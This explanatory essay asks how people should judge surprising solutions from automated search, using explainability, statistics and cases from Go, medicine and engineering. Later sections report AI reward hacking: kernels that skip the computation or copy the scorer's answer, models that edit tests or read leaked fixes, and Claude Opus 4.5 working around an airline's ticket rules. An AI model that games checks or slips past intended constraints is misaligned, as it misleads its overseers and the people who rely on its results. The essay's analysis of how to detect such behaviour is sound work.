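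Michie and Johnston don't think designers can solve the problem by adding explanations to a finished system. A table gives people too little information because it contains only answers, while a program that searches ahead gives them too much because it may have considered a hundred million positions. As an example of too much information, they cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them. Michie and Johnston call the range between these extremes the "human window", in which a machine stores and processes information on a scale that people can follow. They want designers to keep important systems inside the window even if performance suffers, since computers keep getting cheaper relative to people.

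Limiting automated search to concepts people already use could greatly reduce its performance. Thompson's table defended so well because it didn't follow the masters' rule of keeping the king and rook together. A program built from the masters' concepts would have been easier to question, but it would probably have followed that rule and lost sooner.

Michie and Johnston accept opaque software for simpler tasks. If a program schedules jobs better than a human manager, they see no harm in leaving it a black box as long as it does what the manager wants. They insist on explanations where a problem is so difficult that people and machines have to solve it together, and where lives or the management of an economy are at stake. One of their examples is a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain but could not explain its conclusions. Doctors used it only under pressure from higher authority,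 despite its potential to save lives. This shows that a lack of explanation can put people off, but whether the doctors were right to be reluctant depends on how the program's accuracy compared with their own without it.

### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) write in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* that autonomous agents must be able to explain their decisions before people will trust them. A passenger may want to know why a self-driving car has taken an unfamiliar turn, and a commander may ask why a military robot has abandoned a high-priority goal for another one. Their claim is a prediction about what people will trust, so experiments could test it, for instance with robots that deviate from an expected plan. But the premise that only an explanation can outweigh the evidence of error is about what people ought to believe, and a finding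 that they dislike unexplained decisions would not support it.

Langley and colleagues call the ability to explain decisions and the reasoning behind them "explainable agency". An agent with this ability can explain which options it considered while planning, what it expected from each and why it chose one of them. It can also report what it did, in more or less detail, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It does all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. To do this, the agent has to record its decisions and reasons as it goes. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all these requirements. They suggest judging explanations partly by whether people can afterwards predict what the agent will do in new situations. This would help expose explanations that people find satisfying but learn nothing from.

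In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) argues that an explanation must give real insight into why the agent acted, and that a plausible story is not enough if nobody can interpret how the system reached its decision. Agents therefore have to make decisions transparently, and opaque policies learned from large training sets do not qualify.

By this standard, AlphaGo could not have explained move 37, and a rule requiring an explanation first would have prevented it from playing the move. The rule would be easier to meet if an explanation of why a solution works were also enough, no matter who gave it. AlphaDev's sorting shortcut would then pass, because programmers can show why it works, even though that doesn't explain how AlphaDev found it.

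### Reasons that apply even to correct decisions

Langley also describes a driver who speeds, runs red lights and even drives on the sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, while taking care not to hit other cars. This looks reckless to other road users. They would not be satisfied by a proof that the driver took the fastest route, because they object to the broken rules. The driver can answer them only by explaining that the friend's life seemed to be in danger. Langley wants artificial agents to be able to justify their actions in the same way, by referring to the norms of society.

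The other road users don't rely on the driver's judgment, but they have a claim to an explanation because the driver put them at risk. Colleagues can have a similar claim on each other. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, discusses AI systems that write and change code. Their changes may pass the visible tests and still go against the team's earlier design decision. Melo points out that programmers can usually ask a human colleague why a change was necessary and what risks remain, and argues that AI systems need an equivalent.

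In one of Melo's invented examples, a payment service fails on some refunds, and an AI system proposes a correction. The system also gives the developer an assumption to confirm, that no other part of the software has a good reason to leave out the payer's identity. If the assumption is false, the correction could block legitimate refunds, and a test suite without such refunds would not reveal the problem.

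The developer who approves a change is formally responsible for it. Melo argues that this is fair only if the developer has real control over what happens. Otherwise the developer becomes a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the nearest human, who takes the blame when a larger system fails. The argument applies to good changes as well as bad ones, because the developer has to approve a change before knowing how it will turn out. Explanations are one way to give the developer control. Melo also recommends records of who approved what, and the power to interrupt or reverse the system's actions.

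People affected by a decision may want to contest it. If Ana's medicine arrives too late, a proof that the van took the shortest route gives her nothing to object to, but learning that the planner considers only distance lets her ask the company to add a deadline. In *History-aware explanations*, Parra-Ullauri, Garcia-Dominguez and colleagues (2022) present a design for self-adaptive software that shows users the system's past behaviour and the reasons for its decisions, and gives them controls to influence later decisions. They applied it to a case study in network management.

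Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies whether or not the decision was wrong. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, it covers the categories in the Act's Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice among the areas in Annex III.

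The law therefore covers decisions about people, and it gives nobody a right to an explanation of an oddly shaped antenna. Its exception for critical infrastructure also excludes systems that control electricity supplies and road traffic, which resemble the ones that most worried Michie and Johnston.

It is less clear when people can start to use the right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed parts of the AI Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The exceptions, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, do not mention Article 86, so the right appears to be in force already. But the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Since the right covers only high-risk systems, people may not be able to enforce it before then.

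### Experts whom most people cannot follow

Accountability, the law and the wish to contest a decision all give people reasons to want an explanation, even for decisions they already trust. These reasons don't show that trust requires an explanation, and everyday life suggests it doesn't. Patients take medicines whose chemistry they don't understand, and drivers cross bridges without seeing the engineers' calculations. If relying on experts this way is reasonable, software arguably should not have to meet a higher standard.

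The usual reply is that people can question an expert. A patient surprised by a prescription can ask why the doctor did not choose the usual drug. The patient may be unable to judge the pharmacology in the answer, but can find out whether the doctor knew about an allergy, and can take the answer to a second doctor. Questions can therefore produce useful evidence even when the person asking would not understand the full explanation. This supports a weaker requirement than the original premise, namely that someone competent must be able to question the system and check its answers.

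Even this weaker requirement seems too strict for bridges. Most people who cross a bridge have never questioned an engineer. They rely on inspections and on the fact that bridges are generally safe. Human experts' answers have limits too, because people seldom explain their own decisions perfectly, as Langley acknowledges.

Software that answers questions may still fall short of a good doctor. Melo observes that coding assistants often describe what their code does without saying why it suits the project or which alternatives they considered. It also matters whether an objection can change the result. A doctor told about an allergy can prescribe something else, but a route planner with no setting for deadlines will return the same route however often Ana mentions her medicine. Michie and Johnston find the same complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates objects that written words give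 the same answer whenever someone questions them. People still came to rely on writing, including printed tables of logarithms that few of their users could have calculated.

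## Why might surprising solutions be a benefit of automated search?

People use automated search because they can't find the best solutions themselves, so they should expect some of its solutions to surprise them. A route planner that only returned routes the driver would have chosen anyway would save the driver some thinking but no fuel. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the ability to search spaces too large or unintuitive for people as a central promise of AI. On this view, people who accept only solutions they can understand give up part of what they wanted from the search.

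### The price of a smaller choice

If the delivery driver accepts only routes that start with the nearest customer, the driver must reject the 18 km route, and the best remaining route is 22 km.

Such a rule cannot improve on the best available solution, because every solution it allows is already in the full set. If the rule excludes all of the best solutions, the best one left is worse.

A simple model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates whose quality varies independently along a normal distribution, or bell curve, and measures each one perfectly. On average, the best candidate will be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If people can follow only 100 of the candidates, and these are typical of the rest, the best of them will average 2.51. For antennas with a mean efficiency of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best would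 average 82% among all 1,000 and 75% among the 100. Accepting only those 100 would also exclude the best candidate nine times out of ten.

The loss is much smaller if people can follow half the candidates, since the best of 500 averages 3.04. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average best of *n* candidates, (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>. This value grows very slowly with *n*, so a rule has to exclude most candidates before the average best falls much.

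It therefore matters whether a rule requires people to be able to predict a solution or only to follow it afterwards. Requiring prediction would exclude AlphaDev's sorting shortcut, which few programmers would have predicted but many can follow. Solutions that people can follow may also be better than average, because people tend to study methods that work. If so, admitting only those solutions does less harm than it does in the model.

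People can also learn to follow more of the solutions machines find. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only machines have, such as AlphaGo's move 37. The paper looks for ways to find machine-only knowledge and teach it to people, who would then lose less by insisting on solutions they can follow.

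### The optimizer's curse

The model so far assumes that scores measure quality perfectly, but simulators leave things out and tests cover only some cases. Suppose instead that each score is the candidate's quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. The highest-scoring candidate will then usually be both good and lucky, and half of its apparent lead over the average will be error.

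The table gives the average results in standard deviations of quality above the mean.

| Candidates | Best candidate, perfect score | Winning score, noisy score | Winner's true quality, noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased (their errors average zero). For example, if three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the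 highest estimate more often belongs to the best option. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, which they later attributed to an error in their simulation (2007).

The curse is a strong objection to trusting the winner of a large search, because searching more widely also selects for larger mistakes in the score. In the table, the winner of the larger search is still better, at 2.29 compared with 1.77, but the gap between the winner's score and its true quality has grown by the same amount.

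A rule that admits only solutions people can follow may even select better ones, if following a solution lets people judge it accurately. Suppose people can judge 100 such solutions perfectly, while the other 900 have only noisy scores. The best of the 100 has an average quality of 2.51, compared with 2.29 for the solution with the highest noisy score among all 1,000.

However, this advantage comes from better measurement, which does not always require an explanation. If engineers build and accurately test the ten candidates with the highest noisy scores out of 1,000, the best of the ten will average about 3.0. That recovers most of what was lost to the noise. The NASA team did something similar when it built and measured an antenna that had done well in simulation.

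Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate by combining it with what people expected beforehand, a practice they call "disciplined skepticism". In the model, this means halving every score. If all scores are equally noisy, the adjustment lowers expectations without changing which design wins, but if some scores are noisier than others, the winner can change. Suppose a familiar design scores 2.0, with an error variance a quarter of the variance in quality, and a strange design scores 3.0, with an error variance equal to the variance in quality. The adjusted scores are 2.0 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 and 3.0 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so the familiar design is the better choice.

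An engineer can therefore have good reason to rate a strange design below its score, whether or not anyone can explain the design. But the engineer needs to know how much less reliable scores are for strange designs, and may have little data on that.

Bugs can do more damage than random noise. Suppose one candidate in 1,000, on average, exploits a bug and outscores every genuine solution, while all other scores are accurate. A search through 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a candidate, compared with 63% for a search through 1,000. If the exploit is worth no more than an average candidate, the wider search lowers the winner's average true quality from about 2.3 to 1.2.

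### Go without human games

Go is well suited to wide searches because the rules determine who has won. A program may misjudge a position during the game, but the final result corrects it. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from human games, while DeepMind gave its successor, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), report that AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

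DeepMind had also redesigned the neural network, so that result does not isolate the effect of human games. Two of the changes each improved the program by about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days, also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human data.

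AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the corner sequences professionals use, and later preferred variations nobody had known. AlphaGo Master had already beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. Gobet and Sala's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

These matches suggest that some of the best strategies lay outside human practice and that learning from human games made them harder to find. They do not directly test a rule requiring explanations, because the earlier AlphaGo could play moves that nobody understood, and nobody has compared it with a version restricted to moves that professionals could follow.

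In other problems, human ideas have helped the search. *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (2026) is about how many flat cuts it takes to slice every edge of a cube in many dimensions. Automated systems that used language models could slice the six-dimensional cube with five cuts, but the known bounds improved only after researchers studied the systems' results and intervened. If the researchers had been unable to follow any of those results, they would have had less to work with.

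### What professionals learned from the machines

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied whether Go programs had changed how people play. It covered more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a program stronger than any human, estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

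The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before the new programs appeared, these novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, players departed from known sequences earlier. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference fell to about 0.09. Novel moves were still slightly worse on average, so novelty alone was not a sign of quality.

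Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorized the Go programs' moves. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves had also improved. Quality rose even late in the opening, where players face positions they have never seen. The players had apparently learned something they could apply elsewhere, although Go programs mostly supply moves and estimated chances of winning rather than reasons in words.

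Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the increase in novelty and whether the novelty improved the moves. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports at least a link between access to the programs and better play. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

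### Useful surprises and exploited bugs

A good score is harder to define for a robot than for Go. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In one, a team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so it searched in simulation for many gaits that varied in how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

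Another team evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently from side to side, but many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning. Spinning worked better at high speed, was less affected by differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner, even though it looked inefficient.

Odd solutions can also lead to others. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures from one that looked like an alien's face. The eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and a few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. The experience led him to develop novelty search, which selects candidates for being different rather than for being close to a goal. The earlier model treats candidates as independent, but in an evolutionary search each one descends from others. If people reject an odd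 candidate early, they may also lose the good solutions that would have come from it.

Many of the other stories are about loophole solutions. One bug-repair program "fixed" a sorting routine by making it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. A search for better lenses found a system twice as good as earlier ones, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues think surprises in their field probably come most often from a mismatch between what researchers meant to reward and what they actually rewarded. They picked the stories as "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how common useful surprises are.

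The same solution can fail for one purpose and succeed for another. Researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how the arm would move a box without grasping it. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper open and lodged inside. This defeated the point of the experiment, but it might be useful to someone whose robot has a broken gripper.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs to raise their score. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), mathematicians can let it propose anything, as long as the program that checks its proposals is correct. But in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system found loopholes in some checkers, such as when a condition had to hold everywhere but the checker tested only a limited set of points.

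A rule that accepts only solutions people can follow can exclude better ones. Some planning software lets people choose how much plan quality to give up for a plan that needs less explanation. The loss may be worthwhile when the score used to rate solutions is unreliable. But knowing that surprising solutions can be valuable does not help people decide which ones to accept.

In two of the stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection, researchers suspected that something was wrong with a result. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect results. The software was using forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it recorded a force of zero. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a program to select and forward the right input signal, and got one that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected to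 find a bug, but tested the program on every possible case and found that it was correct.

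## How can a correct surprise be told from an error or a loophole?

Feldt's braking software and Hodjat's short program both made their creators suspicious, but only Feldt's software was wrong. A strange result is a reason to check, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong that reason is.

### How far surprise should lower trust

Suppose a reviewer finds 10% of a system's correct outputs strange and 60% of its wrong ones, and 5% of all outputs are wrong. The chance that a strange output is wrong is then:

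P(wrong | strange) = (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.125 = 24%

Of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer finds 125 strange, and 30 of those are wrong. A strange output is nearly five times as likely to be wrong as the average output, but about three in four strange outputs are right.

As with the delivery planner, the chance that a strange output is wrong depends heavily on how often the system errs. With the same reviewer, that chance is 5.7% if the system errs 1% of the time and 72% if it errs 30% of the time.

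Suppose the reviewer can run a test that 99% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones pass. Of the 125 strange outputs, about 94 right ones and three wrong ones pass, so the chance of an error falls from 24% before the test to about 3% among those that pass. The table shows the chance that an output is wrong at each stage. The last column assumes a second, equally strong test whose errors are independent of the first test's.

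| All outputs | Strange outputs | Strange, passed one test | Strange, passed two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 24% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 72% | 21% | 2.6% |

The acceptable chance of error depends on the stakes. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, accepting a solution is worthwhile whenever it is more likely right than wrong. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer could then accept strange outputs without any test. If a wrong solution does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, the chance of error has to be below about 1%. Strange outputs then need two independent tests, because one doesn't reduce the chance of error enough. Outputs that look normal also need a test, because 2.3% of them are wrong.

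These figures also assume that the software has not already used the test to choose its answer. Suppose only one attempt in 100 is right, and the software keeps trying until an attempt passes. Of 10,000 attempts, 99 right ones and 990 wrong ones would pass, so the solution it returns is wrong about 91% of the time. Running the same test again would not help, because every solution the software returns has already passed it. As with the optimizer's curse, a good score from a long search is weaker evidence than it looks.

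### A bug that looked like deep strategy

People sometimes trust an output more because it is strange. In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue, and late in the first game he was clearly winning. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, recalled in an interview on UALR Public Radio (2014) that the computer was calculating a move to prolong the game when, at the last second, it switched to a completely different one. Deep Blue lost a move later.

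According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the designers said that a glitch had kept Deep Blue from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random move. Kasparov mistook the move for deep strategy. In a radio essay for the University of Houston, Boyd recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that this badly shook Kasparov's confidence. IBM's team fixed the bug before the second game, and Deep Blue won the match with two wins and three draws in the remaining five games. Boyd cautions that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play.

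A move's strangeness is evidence that it is good only if good moves look strange more often than bad ones do. That may be true in some chess endings, but Kasparov had no evidence that it was true of Deep Blue in a lost position. Some commentators on AlphaGo's fourth game also thought its mistakes might be good moves because they looked strange.

The computer's logs could have revealed the bug. Kasparov asked for them, but IBM released them only after decommissioning the machine.

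### Patients with asthma

A strange pattern can be accurate and still lead to a deadly decision. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. One program produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

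This made no medical sense, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate below average. If doctors had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have withheld the treatment that made the patients low-risk.

Neural networks predicted the deaths most accurately, but nobody could read what they had learned to see whether it included the asthma pattern or others like it. The researchers considered them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler and slightly less accurate method.

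Testing the programs on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients among them had also received intensive care, so a program that treated asthma as a good sign would have scored better than one that did not. A trial in which doctors sent asthma patients home could have exposed the problem, but it would have endangered those patients.

Reading the model was therefore the practical way to find the mistake. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a later, readable model called a generalized additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, so a doctor can see how much asthma raises or lowers the estimated risk. The model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. It showed that asthma appeared to lower the risk, and that a history of chest pain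 did too.

The model did not show why asthma appeared to help, and explaining it took someone who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma. The pattern is a mistake only for some purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. Someone has to repair the model before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

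### A circuit that depended on its chip

The search can also exploit conditions that will not hold elsewhere. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary algorithm that designed a circuit to tell a high tone from a low one on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rearrange. Thompson loaded every candidate onto a real chip and measured how well it distinguished the tones, whereas most designers would have used a simulation.

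The search could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock, the regular signal that synchronizes the parts of most digital circuits, and it found a circuit that worked. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at a constant value one after another. Fixing many of them made no difference, but fixing certain others made the circuit perform worse, even though no wiring connected them to the part that produced the output. They apparently affected the rest of the circuit through some physical property of the chip that designers normally ignore.

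The circuit worked over the temperature range of about 10 °C the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, it performed worse. An engineer planning to sell thousands of copies could not assume that the circuit would work on other chips or in a cold car.

Thompson wanted to know what evolution could do when it was free to use the physics of the chip, and it produced a very efficient design, so for him the circuit was a success. For an engineer who needed a circuit that worked anywhere, the same design would be a loophole solution, because the specification only required it to distinguish two tones on one chip in one room.

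### Fast code that skipped the work

Automatic tests are especially open to loophole solutions because a search can try so many ways to pass them. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The company reported speed-ups of up to about 100 times.

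Within a day or so, outside programmers found that a kernel with one of the most impressive results was reusing memory that still contained earlier results. The kernel skipped the real computation, and the test accepted those earlier results as its answer. The wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces Sakana's statement. The company had found that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark too. It made its test program more robust, apologized and began to revise its paper.

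Such a system is built to find enormous speed-ups, so the figures alone did not prove that anything was wrong. But an engineer can sometimes tell that a figure is physically impossible without reading the code. For example, if a processor can read at most 2 terabytes of data a second, a kernel that has to read 4 gigabytes needs at least 2 milliseconds. If the test records 0.1 milliseconds, either the kernel has not read all the data or the clock is wrong.

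Later models found similar shortcuts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to write a fast kernel. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer to compare with the kernel's. o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it instead of computing its own. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, also reports that some models changed the tests.

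Code that exploits a loophole in a test passes every time, so the test cannot distinguish it from a correct solution. This makes a loophole harder to catch than a bug like Deep Blue's. A bug produces wrong outputs independently of the test, so a good test will catch most of them. But a search that rewards passing the test will keep any code that passes, including code that exploits loopholes.

### Changing a ticket that nobody may change

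In these cases people agreed about the purpose once they knew the facts. A case from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic had tested the model on τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In one, the model plays an airline's service agent, and a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the correct response under the benchmark is to refuse.

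Under the written policy, "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", and customers in higher cabins can change their flights. So the model instead proposed upgrading the customer to ordinary economy first and then changing the flights. The customer would pay more but get the new date.

The benchmark counted this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* says the solution was insightful and legitimate but failed because nobody had anticipated it. The announcement concedes that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card, a longer technical report published with the model, is more critical. It describes the upgrade as a way to reach "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also reports a second method, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new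 one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

Whether the upgrade was ingenious or a loophole depends on why the airline has the rule. If the airline wants to keep its passenger numbers predictable, any change of date defeats the purpose, whatever the customer pays. If it wants people to pay more for flexibility, a customer who pays for the upgrade seems to be doing that. But according to the system card, the model's reasoning sometimes included the option of moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards. If the airline refunded the difference, the customer would have got the flexibility for free.

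Even when customers pay in full, whether a method is a loophole can depend on how many of them use it. In an invented example, basic economy costs $100 and economy $160, and 100 people buy economy only because they might need to change their flights. The airline earns $16,000 from them. If they all learn to buy basic economy and upgrade only when necessary, and ten upgrade, it earns 90 × $100 + 10 × $160 = $10,600. Helping one grieving passenger this way costs the airline little, but a service agent that offers it to everyone could make the more expensive ticket pointless.

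Mowshowitz (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, thinks the model behaved well. A human agent who knew of the option would probably offer it too, as agents have done for Mowshowitz in the same situation. If the airline dislikes the result, it should fix the rule. But if the airline has told the model to follow the spirit of the rules, the model should obey.

Anthropic found that the model stopped using these methods when the policy explained that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route. The company also corrected the airline test, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The loopholes account for only part of the increase, because the corrections also fixed other mistakes in the tasks and grading.

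The answer key for the physics problems in TheoPhysEval was also wrong in places, but a corrected calculation could settle who was right. The airline case depends on what the airline wanted, which is unknown and can't be calculated.

### Failing the task instead

Microsoft has proposed a stricter requirement for its own models, which would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The requirement is in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published for comment in September 2026 and intended to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code would also bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs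 slowdown*, 2026).

If upgrading the customer in order to change the flights counts as working around the rules, an airline agent that followed this principle would refuse to do it. But the policy allows upgrades and allows customers in economy to change flights, so one could also say that the agent is following the policy. The principle specifies how a model should handle a workaround, but people still have to decide what counts as one.

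Refusing every unforeseen solution also means losing good ones. Suppose the people who wrote the rules would welcome 70 of 100 unforeseen ways to complete a task and object to the other 30. A model that refuses all 100 gives up 70 benefits to avoid 30 harms, which is worthwhile only if the average harm is more than about 2.3 times (70 ÷ 30) the average benefit. That is easier to believe of rules that protect a power grid than of rules that protect the price of a plane ticket. A model that stopped, described what it had found and waited for approval could keep most of the benefits, if someone had time to answer.

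The principle would leave many correct surprises alone. AlphaDev's sorting routine skipped a step that programmers expected, but no rule required that step.

### Four ways to check

People can check a strange solution in several ways, each of which catches different mistakes. They can change the conditions, measure the result another way, find out what the solution depends on, or ask whoever wrote the rule.

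Changing the conditions shows whether a solution relies on something that will be missing when people use it. Thompson could do this by moving the circuit. Anthropic did it after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 test answers by unintended routes. The company removed the leaked information and reran those problems. The model still got eight right, so most of the suspicious answers were within its ability, and the leak had made the score slightly too high.

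A solution that fails under new conditions may still be useful under the old ones. A circuit that works only between 15 °C and 25 °C is fine for a heated laboratory, as long as its users know the limits. Testing under new conditions works only if people think of the right condition to change. For the pneumonia model, that condition was the patients' treatment, which doctors could not safely change.

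A second measurement is useful when the search has had no chance to adapt to it. Staff at the AI company Poolside found that a model in training had improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, to about 64%. This would have put it ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, write that the team became suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. The score had risen because the test files still included the code's change history, where a model could look for the correct repair.

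Researchers can also plan to catch loopholes from the start by keeping some tests hidden. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by AI agents to speed up kernels and improve algorithms. The agents could see their scores on one measure, while the researchers held back a set of realistic tasks. If an agent's visible score rises but its results on the hidden tasks do not improve, it has probably learned to exploit the score.

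However, the second measurement may itself be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, identifies nine of its 154 hard programming problems (about 6%) in which the tests accept only one of several valid outputs or include cases that break the problem's own rules. A program that gives a correct but unexpected answer to such a problem may fail. A reviewer who treats every failure as proof of an error would then reject the kind of solution that automated search is meant to find.

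Inspecting what a solution depends on takes more skill but can reveal problems that no available test would catch. It does not require a full explanation, since Thompson learned which cells mattered without knowing how some of them worked. A reader of o3's kernel only needs to notice that it fetches the answer from the scoring program. For readable models, Caruana recommends looking for sudden jumps at round numbers, which almost always come from human decisions or policies. For example, if the risk of death changes abruptly at a patient's 80th birthday, doctors probably treat people over 80 differently.

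This lends some support to the case for explanation. A partial explanation that shows what a solution relies on can be the only safe way to discover that an accurate model will fail in use. But the explanation has to come from the solution itself. If o3 had described its kernel as an efficient new method, a reviewer who read only that description would not have learned about the shortcut.

Of the four checks, only asking the rule's author can settle a case like the airline ticket. Asking often takes only a message, and the answer can improve the rule for later cases. Anthropic sent its corrections to the developers of τ2-bench, and it advises companies to state both the outcomes and the methods they want to prevent. However, the author may be unavailable or may never have considered the case. An airline manager first hearing about the upgrade has to decide what the rule should mean, and may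 reasonably decide differently after learning how many passengers would use the upgrade.

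## Can a proof replace an explanation?

The checks described so far make an error less likely, but most of them can't rule one out. AlphaDev's team could test the routine for sorting three numbers on every possible arrangement, but most problems have far too many cases for that. For some of these problems, software can supply a proof along with its answer. A proof can show people that a strange solution is right even if they never understand how the software found it.

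### Answers that come with a certificate

In 2011 the computer scientists Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed certifying algorithms, programs that return a certificate with every answer. Users can rely on a confirmed answer even if the program is long and full of errors, because they only have to trust the simple checker that confirmed it.

In an invented example, a factory makes x batches of paint and y batches of varnish a day. It earns $3,000 on each batch of paint and $2,000 on each batch of varnish, so the manager wants to maximize 3x + 2y. There are three limits:

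- The mixing tank can handle four batches in total, so x + y ≤ 4.
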